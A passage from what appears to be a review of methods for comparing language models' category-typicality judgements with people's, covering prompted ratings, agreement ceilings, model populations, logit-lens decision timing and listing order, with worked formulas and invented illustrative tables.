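However, human raters need some supervision. Heyman and Heyman warn that people doing a tedious online task may have a chatbot fill in the answers. Researchers commonly exclude anyone whose ratings correlate poorly with the average, but ChatGPT would have passed this check in nearly every category. A researcher trying to compare a model with people might therefore be comparing it with another model.

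Two of the studies above make it unlikely that recall explains all the success of prompted ratings. One used tweets from 2023, after GPT-4's main training data ended in September 2021. In the other, Siew and colleagues collected their own human ratings because hardly any of their words appeared in existing databases. Neither study used lists of birds or furniture, though, so recall could still have raised the scores for those.

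### Tied scores and order effects

Models often use only part of a rating scale. Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers even when decimals were allowed, which produces many ties on a scale from 1 to 7. They suggest a longer scale of whole numbers, such as 1 to 100.

Where a model's probabilities are available, a better remedy is to weight each possible answer by its probability. Suppose a model's most likely rating is 3 for both the ostrich and the penguin, with these invented probabilities:

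| Bird | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | .1 | .6 | .3 | 3.2 |
| Penguin | .4 | .5 | .1 | 2.7 |

Weighting the ratings separates two birds that would otherwise tie. In Siew and colleagues' study, weighting raised the correlation for pleasantness from .76 to .78.

A model can also correlate highly with people's ratings even when many of its scores are tied. If it correctly split a long list into a more typical half and a less typical half, and gave every item within a half the same score, its Spearman correlation with people would be about .87. With three equal groups it would be about .94. For k equal groups, the highest possible value is √(1 − 1/k²). Researchers should therefore report how many different scores the model gave with the correlation.

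Stretching or squeezing the scale matters less. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) gives the example of "bicycle" and "bid", which people rated 6.81 and 3.42 for concreteness. One small model rated them 4.73 and 4.50, and GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96. All three rated "bicycle" as more concrete, so the rank order is the same.

Order effects are a problem mainly when the model rates a whole list. An eagle may get a higher score after a penguin than after a robin. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the same list in two random orders and correlating the ratings. Conde and colleagues take a correlation below about .96 as a sign that the answers depend on each other, or that the items are too alike to separate reliably.

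Gupta and colleagues suggest asking the model which of two items is more typical, so no rating scale is needed. But a list of 49 items, the median in their study, has 1,176 pairs. The researcher should also ask about each pair in both orders, in case the model favours the item that comes first.

### Textbook answers

Even if a model's training data contains no table of norms, it may repeatedly state that robins are typical birds and penguins are not, because psychologists use this example so often. The model can then give the standard answer without comparing the birds. Gupta and colleagues' prompt made this more likely by explaining that people recognise a robin faster than a penguin. Birds were not one of their eight categories, so the example revealed few answers directly, but it did indicate which psychological effect the researchers were looking for.

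Models favour standard answers when they name category members. According to *The One-Word Census*, oak made up 95 per cent of models' answers when they had to name a tree, compared with 31 per cent of people's first answers. For fruit, 14 per cent of people said orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

A model's ratings can also follow a pattern more closely than people's ratings do. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier than abstract ones, and Osaka University's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026) reports that some models' ratings exaggerate relationships of this kind. A researcher could test typicality ratings for the same exaggeration by checking whether family resemblance predicts the model's ratings better than it predicts people's.

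Another test is to change the context. People who read about a truck driver having a doughnut ranked milk above tea, reversing the usual order. A model that only repeats the standard order would still rank tea above milk. The contexts should be new, because the truck driver example has also been published. Asking the model how it chose its ratings is less useful. Conde and colleagues point out that it may describe what a textbook says to consider, regardless of how it produced the rating.

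A standard answer can still be right, since the average of a hundred people's ratings is itself a kind of standard answer. A researcher who only needs to choose typical and untypical birds for an experiment may not mind where the model's ranking came from. The source matters more if the researcher wants to know whether the model has learned typicality from how people write about birds in general.

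### Why prompted ratings often match people better

One advantage of prompted ratings over the other two methods is that the model gets the same question as people. The prompt names the category and specifies typicality, while probabilities and embeddings also reflect other things the model has learned about a word.

The advantage depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. In a working paper that preceded their article, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on the same mystery and non-mystery books:

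| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | .90 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | .81 |
| text-embedding-ada-002, cosine similarity | .76 |
| BERT without further training, cosine similarity | .07 |
| GPT-3, prompted | −.06 |

The version of GPT-3 tested was small and could hardly do the task, and embeddings did far better. A low correlation from a weak model may therefore mean only that the model did not follow the question.

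It is hard to tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from prompting, because GPT-4 is also a much more capable model than BERT. To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, researchers would have to compare prompted ratings with the other methods in a single model.

The methods also measure different things. Probabilities are evidence of which continuations of a sentence are likely under the model, and embeddings are evidence of how it arranges words internally. Prompted ratings are evidence that the model can produce people's typicality ranking when asked, but they don't show where that ranking comes from.

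Agreement with people's ratings is not evidence that typicality affects anything else the model does, which was Rosch's second condition for saying that a category has internal structure. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and other responses for abstract words such as "justice". Their models came close to people when rating words on scales the researchers named. When the models instead listed properties freely, the kinds of property they gave for each word correlated with people's at .38 at best, compared with above .9 between groups of people.

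## Judging a model's score against human agreement

To interpret a correlation of .4 or .7 between a model's typicality ranking and people's average ranking, we need to know the agreement ceiling, which is the highest correlation that any ranking could reach with those human data, and the correlation that one ordinary person would reach. We can calculate both from pairwise agreement between people.

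### The perfect predictor and the single person

Rescale each person's ratings to a variance of 1, as in the split-half calculation, and treat each rating as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is the person's own. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the shared part has a variance of r, because only the shared part makes their ratings go together. In the average of a very large group the personal parts cancel out, which leaves the shared part with a standard deviation of √r. One person's covariance with that average is also r, so

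one person's correlation with a large group's average = r / (1 × √r) = √r

A perfect predictor would give exactly the shared part. It would correlate at 1 with the average of an unlimited number of raters. With n raters, some of their personal opinions remain in the average, and the ceiling is the square root of the average's reliability:

perfect predictor's correlation = √(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

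| Pairwise agreement | One person against a large group | Perfect predictor against 10 people | Perfect predictor against 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .55 | .90 | .99 |
| .45 | .67 | .94 | .99 |
| .60 | .77 | .97 | over .99 |

The ceiling is close to 1 for Rosch's norms, which average the ratings of 209 students, but it is lower for small groups. Conde and colleagues advise researchers to collect ratings until their reliability is above .8. At .8, a perfect predictor would reach √.8, or about .89. If the model's ratings also vary from run to run, the ceiling falls to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

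People disagree more about some items than others, but the formulas treat every item as equally hard to agree on. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate the ceiling while allowing for these differences.

Both yardsticks fit a large set of real ratings quite well. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) analysed 140 recordings of people speaking English as a second language, which about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. The mean pairwise agreement was .39, so we would expect one rater to correlate with the group at about .63. The observed mean correlation was .62, and the ceiling was .99. However, the median rater reached .73 in the comparison with Uehara's automatic scorer. A few raters who agree with hardly anyone can pull the mean down, so a model that beats the mean may still do worse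 than most raters.

### Using the wrong yardstick

Pairwise agreement between raters is too low a standard for a model that is compared with average ratings. *SimLex-999* (2014), a widely used test of whether models judge word similarity as people do, reports a pairwise agreement of .67. One person would correlate with the average ratings at about √.67, or .82, so a model that correlated with them at .70 would do worse than a person, even though .70 is higher than .67. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a later version in several languages, therefore reports both pairwise agreement and the correlation of each rater with the average of the others.

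The correlation between two groups of people is also lower than the ceiling, because both groups' averages contain error and a perfect predictor has none. When Chlapanis and colleagues compared models' ratings of nouns with people's, they took the estimated correlation between two groups, .87, as the highest score a model could reach. By the formula above, a perfect predictor would reach about √.87, or .93. Their best model scored .76, so it was about .17 below the ceiling rather than .11.

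### Models at .4 and .69

The best of the early models that Misra and colleagues tested correlated with Rosch's ratings at about .4, and GPT-4o-mini's English ratings correlated at .69 with how often people named each item. Squaring each correlation gives the pairwise agreement of a group in which a typical person would score the same as the model. For .4 this is .16, well below the .3 to .6 that Barsalou found, so by this measure the early model does worse than a typical person. For .69 it is .48, near the middle of Barsalou's range, so GPT-4o-mini does about as well as a typical person.

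This comparison is unfair because the human data are of different kinds. Barsalou's figures are for typicality ratings, while the .69 is a correlation with production frequency. If people's average typicality ratings correlated with production frequency at .7, a model that reproduced those averages perfectly would score only .7, and GPT-4o-mini would do almost as well. If the correlation were .9, GPT-4o-mini would be well below it. We would need people's typicality ratings of the same items to know which case is closer to the real one. The problem with the .4 is that it is a single correlation over ten categories, and people's agreement over such a mixed list may differ from their agreement about birds alone. Heyman and Heyman's comparison of ChatGPT with individual Dutch students avoids both problems because ChatGPT and the students all rated typicality and the researchers treated each category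 separately.

A model's score can also be compared with the agreement between two sets of human norms. Conde and colleagues point out that a low correlation with one set is weaker evidence against a model if other human ratings also match that set poorly. For example, Uyeda and Mandler's average ratings of birds correlated with Rosch's at only .713. A model whose ratings of the same birds correlated with Rosch's at .7 would match her students about as well as Uyeda and Mandler's 50 students in San Diego did.

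The same reasoning applies to scores that are not correlations. *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) used data from people who had picked the most and the least typical of five pictures in a category. Its best image model predicted both choices 15.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the estimated ceiling, based on predicting each person's choices from those of the others, was 32.75 per cent. The model's score was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to the ceiling.

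### One subject or a crowd

Since averaging raises a group's correlation with the general opinion, we can ask how many people's average would match a model's score. If the model correlates at c with a large group's average, the number is

k = c²(1 − r) / (r(1 − c²))

| Pairwise agreement | People needed to match a model at .4 | People needed to match a model at .69 |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
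| .45 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| .60 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured this number directly for GPT-4. He collected new human ratings for four published sets of norms, such as how concrete or pleasant words are, and averaged ratings from more and more people until the result matched the published averages as well as GPT-4 did. Every set required at least two people, and some required only two. Combining GPT-4's ratings with people's gave better results than either alone.

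A model can match the group average better than most individuals do and still do no better than the mean of a few people's ratings. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group average better than those of 29 out of 36 people, but only about as well as the mean of two people. Both can be true because the first few people added to an average improve it the most. With a pairwise agreement of .3, one person's ratings correlate with the group average at .55 on average, and the mean of two people's ratings correlates at .68.

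Even a model that is worth two people can't fully replace them, because two people's ratings, unlike one model's, give some idea of how much people disagree. Running the model again may not help, because its answers may hardly change. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that when models gave the first word that a cue suggested, the answers of the largest model, Qwen, varied very little even at the high temperature of 2.

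### Artificial populations

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, argued that a single model is as weak a basis for general conclusions as a single person. They made 50 versions of each of nine models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by switching off a different random tenth of the model's neurons for each version. They then repeated Misra and colleagues' test on every version, measuring the probability of the category name after each of Rosch's items.

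The probabilities rose with typicality in nearly every category, but the correlation across all items was lower for the populations than for the original models. Roberts and colleagues concluded that single models tend to exaggerate such effects. Masked models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, had higher correlations than left-to-right models such as GPT-2.

They also measured how much the 50 versions' probabilities for each item varied, by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This measure of uncertainty rose as items became less typical in masked models, much as people are less sure about poor examples, but it fell in left-to-right models. Roberts and colleagues speculate that people rarely write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", so a model trained to continue text may make uncertain predictions about what follows a typical item. They could not test this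 because GPT-2's training text is not public.

The uncertainty score divides the standard deviation by the mean, which may explain part of the result in masked models. Suppose the mean probability of "bird" is .20 for the robin, with a standard deviation of .02, and .08 for the penguin, with a standard deviation of .016. The versions differ less about the penguin in absolute terms, but its uncertainty score is .20 and the robin's is .10. Dividing by the mean was reasonable, since the spread generally grew with the mean, but it raises the score of any item with a low probability unless the spread shrinks in proportion.

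It is also doubtful that these versions resemble a population of people, because they all learned from the same text and differ only in which neurons are missing, whereas people have had different experiences. Roberts and colleagues do not claim such a resemblance. For three of the nine models, they found no statistically significant difference between the population's probabilities and the original model's. The method is better suited to checking whether a result holds after small changes to a model than to estimating how much people disagree.

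### Diversity after alignment training

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether changing the prompt or the temperature produces a more varied population. They used five pairs of open models, each model with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had gone through alignment training, which adjusts a model to give answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer.

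In one task, the models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. Murthy and colleagues compared how much each simulated person's two answers differed with how much answers differed between people. This is similar to comparing test-retest consistency with pairwise agreement. Human participants scored 15.82 on the resulting measure of diversity, and no model scored near that.

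In the other task, participants answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. For human participants, this probability was .43 for animals and .69 for American politicians. Only a few language models without alignment training reached the human level. Unlike people, the language models generally did not show greater diversity for politicians than for animals.

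Aligned models were generally less diverse than their partners in both tasks, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. Describing a person's age, home town and job in the prompt increased diversity less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences did.

In the similarity task, any two simulated people agreed about as often as two humans did, or less often. But their disagreements rarely formed consistent groups, so they looked more like random variation than like different concepts. A model's pairwise agreement could therefore match people's even if its disagreements had a different cause.

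Neither task measured typicality, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. The study is good evidence that random answers are a poor substitute for differences between people, but weak evidence about how diverse current models are.

### Real differences and habits of scale use

Another way to form a crowd is to use several different models. This helps only if they differ in their opinions of the items and not just in how they use the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff separated these possibilities by treating each rating as a sum:

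rating = overall average + word + model + model's own view of that word + random variation

The word term measures what the models agree on, and the model term measures a model's tendency to rate everything high or low. Agreement on the words accounted for 32 per cent of the variation. The models' individual judgements accounted for 17 per cent on average, ranging from 5 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34 per cent for how masculine or feminine it seems.

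The following invented ratings show which habits the method removes.

| Model | Robin | Eagle | Penguin | Difference from model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 3 | – |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | Lower ratings throughout |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | Narrower range |
| D | 7 | 3 | 5 | Different order |

The model term accounts for B's lower ratings. But it is a single number for each model, so it cannot account for C's narrow range, and the analysis would count some of that as C's own view of the birds. Part of the 17 per cent may therefore still reflect how models use the scale. Scale use is unlikely to explain all of it, because Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's departures on one scale better from its own departures on the other scales than from another model's, and narrow ranges alone would not easily produce that pattern. A Spearman correlation avoids the problem because A, B and C all rank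 the birds in the same order.

Models differ, so a result from one is a poor guide to the rest. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and their estimates correlated with people's at .38 to .85. Averaging over a group of models reduced this variation, but averaging cannot remove errors that the models share. In Chlapanis and colleagues' study, models listed properties of abstract words, and their lists resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. Adding more models would therefore have brought the average closer to the models' shared answers than to the human ones.

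### Checking a correlation

A researcher should calculate a model's score separately for each category before comparing it with either yardstick. Pooling categories can hide agreement, as with the birds and furniture whose similarity scores were at different levels, but it can also make a model seem to agree with people when it doesn't. In this invented example, higher ratings mean more typical.

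| Item | Category | People's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fruit | 7 | 5 |
| Pear | Fruit | 6 | 6 |
| Plum | Fruit | 5 | 7 |
| Rug | Furniture | 3 | 1 |
| Radio | Furniture | 2 | 2 |
| Picture | Furniture | 1 | 3 |

The model reverses people's order in both categories, so the correlation within each is −1. But the Spearman correlation over all six items is .54, about what one person would score in a group with a pairwise agreement of .3. It is positive only because the model, like people, gives the furniture items lower scores than the fruit items.

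Four more checks make a score easier to interpret:

- **Report the spread over categories.** Give the lowest and highest correlations as well as the mean. Roberts and colleagues found that BERT's correlation for a category was closely related to how often the category's items appeared in its training text (r = .7 over all ten categories, or .98 without tools and toys, which they left out after seeing the results). A mean over common categories may therefore not apply to rare ones.
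- **Compare the model with simple baselines.** These include word frequency and counts of short word sequences. Suppose a model correlates at .43 with people, word frequency correlates at .32 with people, and the model correlates at .5 with word frequency. With frequency held constant, the model's correlation with people is (.43 − .32 × .5) / √((1 − .32²)(1 − .5²)), or .33.
- **Give intervals.** For one category of 49 items, a correlation of .69 has a 95 per cent interval of about .51 to .81. With 15 items, it is about .27 to .89, which includes scores well below and well above a typical person's. To compare two models, draw items at random with replacement many times, and calculate the difference between the models' correlations each time. When Uehara did this, adding a language model's judgement to the automatic scorer raised its correlation by .054, with an interval of .017 to .108.
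- **Inspect the items with the largest gaps.** They may have something in common. Conde and colleagues mention that GPT-4 consistently overrated how similar words with opposite meanings are, which a single correlation would not reveal. It also helps to check how sure we are of the human average. For the tomato as a vegetable, the standard error of Uyeda and Mandler's mean is about .33, so a model that differs from it by half a point may not be wrong.

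## Looking for a counterpart of retrieval speed in a model

People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. A model can produce typicality ratings that match people's without processing robins and penguins differently. To look for such a difference, a researcher needs to measure something in the model that can be compared with people's response times.

Timing the model with a clock does not work. Hu and Franke (2024) point out in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* that a language model performs the same kind of computation on any input. It uses the same fixed stack of layers for a robin as for a penguin. The time an answer takes depends on the hardware, prompt length and server load. It also depends on spelling, because the model writes one piece of a word at a time, so a two-piece word takes about twice as long as a one-piece word.

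Standard image-recognition networks have the same limitation. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) describes a new network whose response times vary much as people's do. With an existing language model, a researcher can instead look at which layer the answer appears in, the order in which the model names category members, or how much it writes before answering.

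### Reading an answer from each layer

Each layer of a model produces a vector for the current position in the text. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied this last step to the vectors from earlier layers. The resulting probabilities made intuitive sense and gradually approached the model's final prediction. The method, known as the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

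Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to compare a correct answer with a wrong one at every layer. After "A whale is a type of", for example, the correct category is "mammal" and the tempting wrong one is "fish". The log-odds at a layer are

log-odds = log p(correct category) − log p(competing category)

Log-odds of 0.7 mean that the correct category is about twice as probable as the other, and log-odds of −0.7 mean the reverse.

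The time to decision is the earliest layer from which the log-odds stay at or above zero until the end. If they are still negative at the last layer, the time to decision is the total number of layers. The formula in the second version of the paper takes the latest such layer instead of the earliest, which is presumably a misprint. The last layer always qualifies when the final answer is correct, so every item would get the same score.

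A separate measure, called change of mind, is the largest lead the wrong answer ever had, minus any lead it still has at the end. This table shows both measures for an imaginary model with six layers.

| Animal | Correct or competing category | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Time to decision | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | fish or mammal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1 | 0 |
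| Whale | mammal or fish | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Bat | mammal or bird | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 | 6 | 0.8 |

The whale's positive value at layer 1 does not count, because the log-odds turn negative at layer 2. The bat scores 6 because the model never reaches the right answer, so a researcher should analyse wrong answers separately, as psychologists do with people's response times. With the formula as printed, all three animals would score 6.

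The time to decision differs from a person's response time because a person stops once they have decided, while the model always runs all six layers. The researcher can find the time to decision only afterwards, because it depends on the later layers and the right answer.

A closer counterpart would be a rule that decides when the model stops, based only on what it has computed so far. Suppose the model answers as soon as either category leads by 1. It then answers "fish" correctly for the salmon at layer 4 and "fish" incorrectly for the whale at layer 3. If it waits for a lead of 1.5, it still answers at layer 4 for the salmon, but it gets the whale right at layer 6. Requiring a larger lead delays the answer for the untypical animal, as in McCloskey and Glucksberg's account of how people accumulate evidence. Engineers already use such rules, called early exit, to reduce computation. In a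 model with early exit, even clock time could depend on typicality.

### Later answers where a wrong one is tempting

Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models, from a 12-layer version of GPT-2 to a 126-layer version of Llama 3.1. Besides the animals, they used capital cities, logical arguments and sentences about people's professions. Some items had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for the capital of Illinois.

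On these items, the models generally reached a lasting lead for the correct answer later. Change-of-mind scores were also generally higher for the capitals and the animals, but not for the arguments or the professions. For the capitals, the middle layers of the mid-sized OLMo 2 13B ranked cities like Chicago above the real capitals, and the later layers reversed that order. Throughout their layers, the smallest GPT-2 ranked the wrong city higher and the largest Llama ranked the right one higher.

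As models grew, the difference in time to decision between items with and without a tempting wrong answer shrank. A larger model may therefore be a worse match for human speed even if it rates typicality better. For example, if the right answer leads from the first layers for both the whale and the salmon, the time to decision can't predict that people find the whale harder.

The logit lens can miss a right answer that an earlier layer already contains, because only the last layer was trained to produce vectors that the final step can decode. The time to decision is therefore the layer at which the answer becomes decodable, which may be later than the layer at which the model computes it. An alternative method, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. Hu and colleagues found similar results with it in the models for which a trained version was available.

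Some independent evidence suggests that depth is related to time. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) compared predictions from different layers with measurements of people reading. Earlier layers corresponded better to how long people's eyes rested on a word, which is a fast measure. Later layers corresponded better to slower measures, such as a brain response called the N400. These results match layers to kinds of measurement, but they do not show that a word takes a person longer to read when its prediction settles at a later layer.

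### Predicting people's mouse movements

For the animals, Hu and colleagues compared the models with human data from *Design factors in mouse-tracking* (Kieslich, Schoemann and colleagues, 2019). In this experiment, 108 people sorted 19 animals, 13 typical of their category and six untypical. Two categories, such as mammal and fish, appeared in the top corners of a screen. Two seconds later, a start button appeared at the bottom. When the person clicked it, the animal's name appeared, and the computer recorded the mouse's position every 10 milliseconds until the person chose a category.

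About 93 per cent of the answers were correct. On correct trials, the mouse cursor strayed further towards the wrong category when the animal was untypical. The table gives the cursor's average maximum distance from a straight path, in pixels.

| How people answered | Typical animals | Untypical animals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the category | 143 | 288 | 145 |
| Moving the mouse onto it | 52 | 79 | 27 |

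The effect was about five times as large when people classifying the same animals had to click. People who had to click sometimes went straight to the wrong category and then across to the right one, while the others mostly moved in straight or slightly curved lines. Psychologists have taken sharp turns as a sign that a quick first answer gives way to a slower second one, and smooth curves as a sign that both answers compete throughout. Kieslich and colleagues could get a pattern that fit one theory or the other just by changing how people gave their answers.

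A shift from "fish" to "mammal" across a model's layers is therefore hard to match to a particular process in people. In *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with the same 19 animals and 60 other people, and add that nobody yet knows exactly how a developing preference guides the hand.

Hu and colleagues tested whether measures from a model's layers help predict people's behaviour once the model's final output is known. They first predicted each human measure from the final layer alone, using the overall certainty of its output and the probability of each answer. Then they added one measure from the layers and checked whether the prediction improved. Some of these measures came from the log-odds: the sum of the positive values across the layers, the sum of the negative values, and the layer at which the log-odds rose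 most.

The layers often helped. In a detailed analysis of three Llama 2 models, the improvements for the animals were largest for response time and for the time at which the computer mouse accelerated most. The middle layers favoured the wrong category less for the animals than for the capitals, so the layers could help without a strong swing between answers.

The animal result is weaker evidence than it may seem from the number of people. The 108 people gave about 1,900 correct answers, but a model has one value of each measure per animal, so each measure gives only 19 values to compare with people's times. The Llama 2 analysis allowed for differences between people but not between animals. It also started from four final-layer measures and all their interactions, which gives up to 16 adjustable numbers for 19 animals. A layer measure could improve the fit by matching accidental differences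 among a few animals.

The tasks also differed. The people read German and knew both categories in advance, while the models continued an English sentence that mentioned neither category. Hu and colleagues included both options in one of their tests with capitals. A stronger test would give the models both options for the animals too, fit the regression on some animals, and predict people's average times for others. Hampton's experiment, with 531 items, shows that collecting enough verification times is practical.

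### Untypical members and tempting alternatives

Even a perfect prediction of these times would not show that a model's layers reflect typicality. Kieslich and colleagues call an animal untypical when it shares features with both its own category and the competing one. The whale is an untypical mammal and easy to mistake for a fish. Either fact could explain why people hesitate and why the right answer appears late in a model.

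The capital cities are a reason to suspect the competitor. Nobody needs to judge how typical Springfield is as a capital, yet the models still settled later on such items than on those without a tempting alternative. To find out how much each factor contributes, a researcher needs all four of these combinations:

| | No tempting alternative | Tempting alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member | Robin: bird or fish? | Spider: arachnid or insect? |
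| Untypical member | Ostrich: bird or fish? | Whale: mammal or fish? |

The experiment with 19 animals compares items like the robin with items like the whale, which differ both in typicality and in whether there is a tempting wrong category. If typicality matters by itself, people should be slower with the ostrich than with the robin, and the model should need more layers. If only the competing category matters, people should be slow with the spider and the whale but as fast with the ostrich as with the robin. A researcher can also keep the animal the same and change the competing category. Asking whether a whale is a mammal or an insect removes most of the temptation to choose the wrong category, but the whale is still just as atypical a mammal.

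A model's early layers may also favour "fish" over "mammal" whatever the animal, because "fish" is a much more common word. The model would then reach the correct category earlier for the salmon and later for the whale. Suppose that at layer 3 of the imaginary model, the log-odds of "fish" over "mammal" are already 1.0 after the word "A" alone. Correcting for this lowers the log-odds of the correct category from 0.9 to −0.1 for the salmon and raises them from −1.2 to −0.2 for the whale, so the two animals are almost level. Hu and colleagues measured the probabilities after "A" in the Llama 2 models, but only for comparison, and left them out of the regressions.

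Comparing a robin with an ostrich, when the choice for each is "bird" or "fish", avoids this problem because the category words are the same. The time to decision would be a convincing counterpart of verification time if it rose as typicality fell across many such items, with the familiarity of the animals' names held constant, and if it also predicted people's verification times for items not used to choose the measure.

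### Which members a model names first

When people list the members of a category, they tend to name typical ones early and often. A model can also write a list. The members then compete with each other, so the question doesn't need to include a competing category.

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, compared Italian lists from people and models, using categories narrower than bird or furniture. They asked 365 people to name kinds of everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, covering 187 nouns in all. Each person received 15 or 16 nouns, so about 30 people answered for each noun. They kept the 1,696 answers given by at least a tenth of the people who responded to that noun.

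They then calculated each answer's availability from how many people gave it and how early it came in their lists. Availability had a correlation of .95 with production frequency but only −.15 with average position in the lists, so it mainly measures how many people think of an answer, and only slightly how soon they think of it.

Eight models, including two that can also process images, each produced five lists for every noun. Mistral's NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, matched people best. Its most available answer was the same as theirs for 25 per cent of the nouns. For dog, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. NeMo's top five included three of these, plus the beagle and the Siberian husky. To judge whether 25 per cent is high or low, we would need to know how often two groups of 30 people agree on the top answer. Five lists are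 also too few to establish a model's own order precisely.

Pedrotti and colleagues also tested typicality without lists, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, on average per word piece. If the average natural log-probability is −2, the perplexity is e², or about 7.4. For each noun, they put people's most and least available answers into separate sentences of the form "A shot glass is a type of glass". They counted the model as correct if the sentence with the more available answer had the lower perplexity, which would happen half the time by chance.

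| How far apart the two answers were in availability | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Less than .2 | .59 | .41 |
| .2 to .4 | .61 | .49 |
| More than .4 | .70 | .53 |

The larger model was right on a little under two thirds of the pairs, clearly better than chance, and the smaller one was no better than chance. Both did best on the pairs where people's preference was strongest. The models could not have seen the human lists in training, because Pedrotti and colleagues had not published them.

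Perplexity is a poor substitute for speed, though. It covers the whole sentence, so the frequency and spelling of the item's name affect it, as they do when a model predicts the item. Measuring only the probability of the category word would reduce both effects, but it would still not measure time.

Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied the order in which people and models list animals. Each of the 82 people had three minutes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their lists while role-playing people with 30 different occupations, at eight temperatures. The researchers set the models no time limit, because a model's writing speed is not comparable with a person's, and matched the lengths of the lists instead.

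They represented the animals by embeddings from a separate model and measured the distance between consecutive animals in each list. Consecutive animals were farther apart on average in people's lists than in those of any of the three models, and people's lists were more spread out around their own average. At some temperatures a model matched people on some measures, but no setting matched them on all the measures at once.

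The researchers measured each list's spread around its own centre, so a list can be narrow without being typical, as a list of only seabirds would be. The models' lists also have nothing like the pauses people make when listing members of a category, because a model writes each word at about the same rate.

The probability that a model names a particular bird first is a better counterpart of the time a person takes to think of that bird. Counting first answers over many runs may not be enough to measure it. In the existing human data that *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* uses, people gave 30 different answers when asked for the first word that "beach" brought to mind. Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times, so every other answer tied at zero.

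Reading the probabilities directly solves this, and it does not matter which temperature the researcher chooses. If a model gives the robin a probability of .6, the sparrow .3 and the penguin .1, halving the temperature changes these to about .78, .20 and .02, but the order stays the same. The researcher could then test whether people take longer to give their first answer when they name a bird with a lower probability in the model. The birds' names should be about equally common, for the same reason as when a model scores items by their probability after the category name.

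### How much a model writes before answering

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer. Each word still uses a fixed number of layers, but the number of words can vary, so the total computation can differ between a robin and a penguin. In this respect, the length of the reasoning is more like response time than the time to decision is, because the model stops sooner on some items.

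The length of a model's written reasoning can vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A model may write more about a penguin because there is more to mention, such as that it swims and cannot fly, even if the question is easy. It may also restate every question or check every answer. People usually confirm that a penguin is a bird in about a second, without reasoning in words, so long written reasoning may be more like how people work through a hard problem than how they make this quick judgement.

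A researcher who wants to use output length as a counterpart of retrieval speed should run each item many times, take the median number of tokens before a correct answer, and compare it with people's response times for the same items. The items should include both the ostrich and the whale, because a model may write more about the whale only to explain why it isn't a fish.

The researcher should also limit the length of the model's reasoning. If the model needs its reasoning to classify a penguin, cutting the reasoning short should cause more errors for penguins than for robins, as time pressure does in people. If it answers just as accurately without reasoning, the extra words about the penguin did not help it reach the answer.
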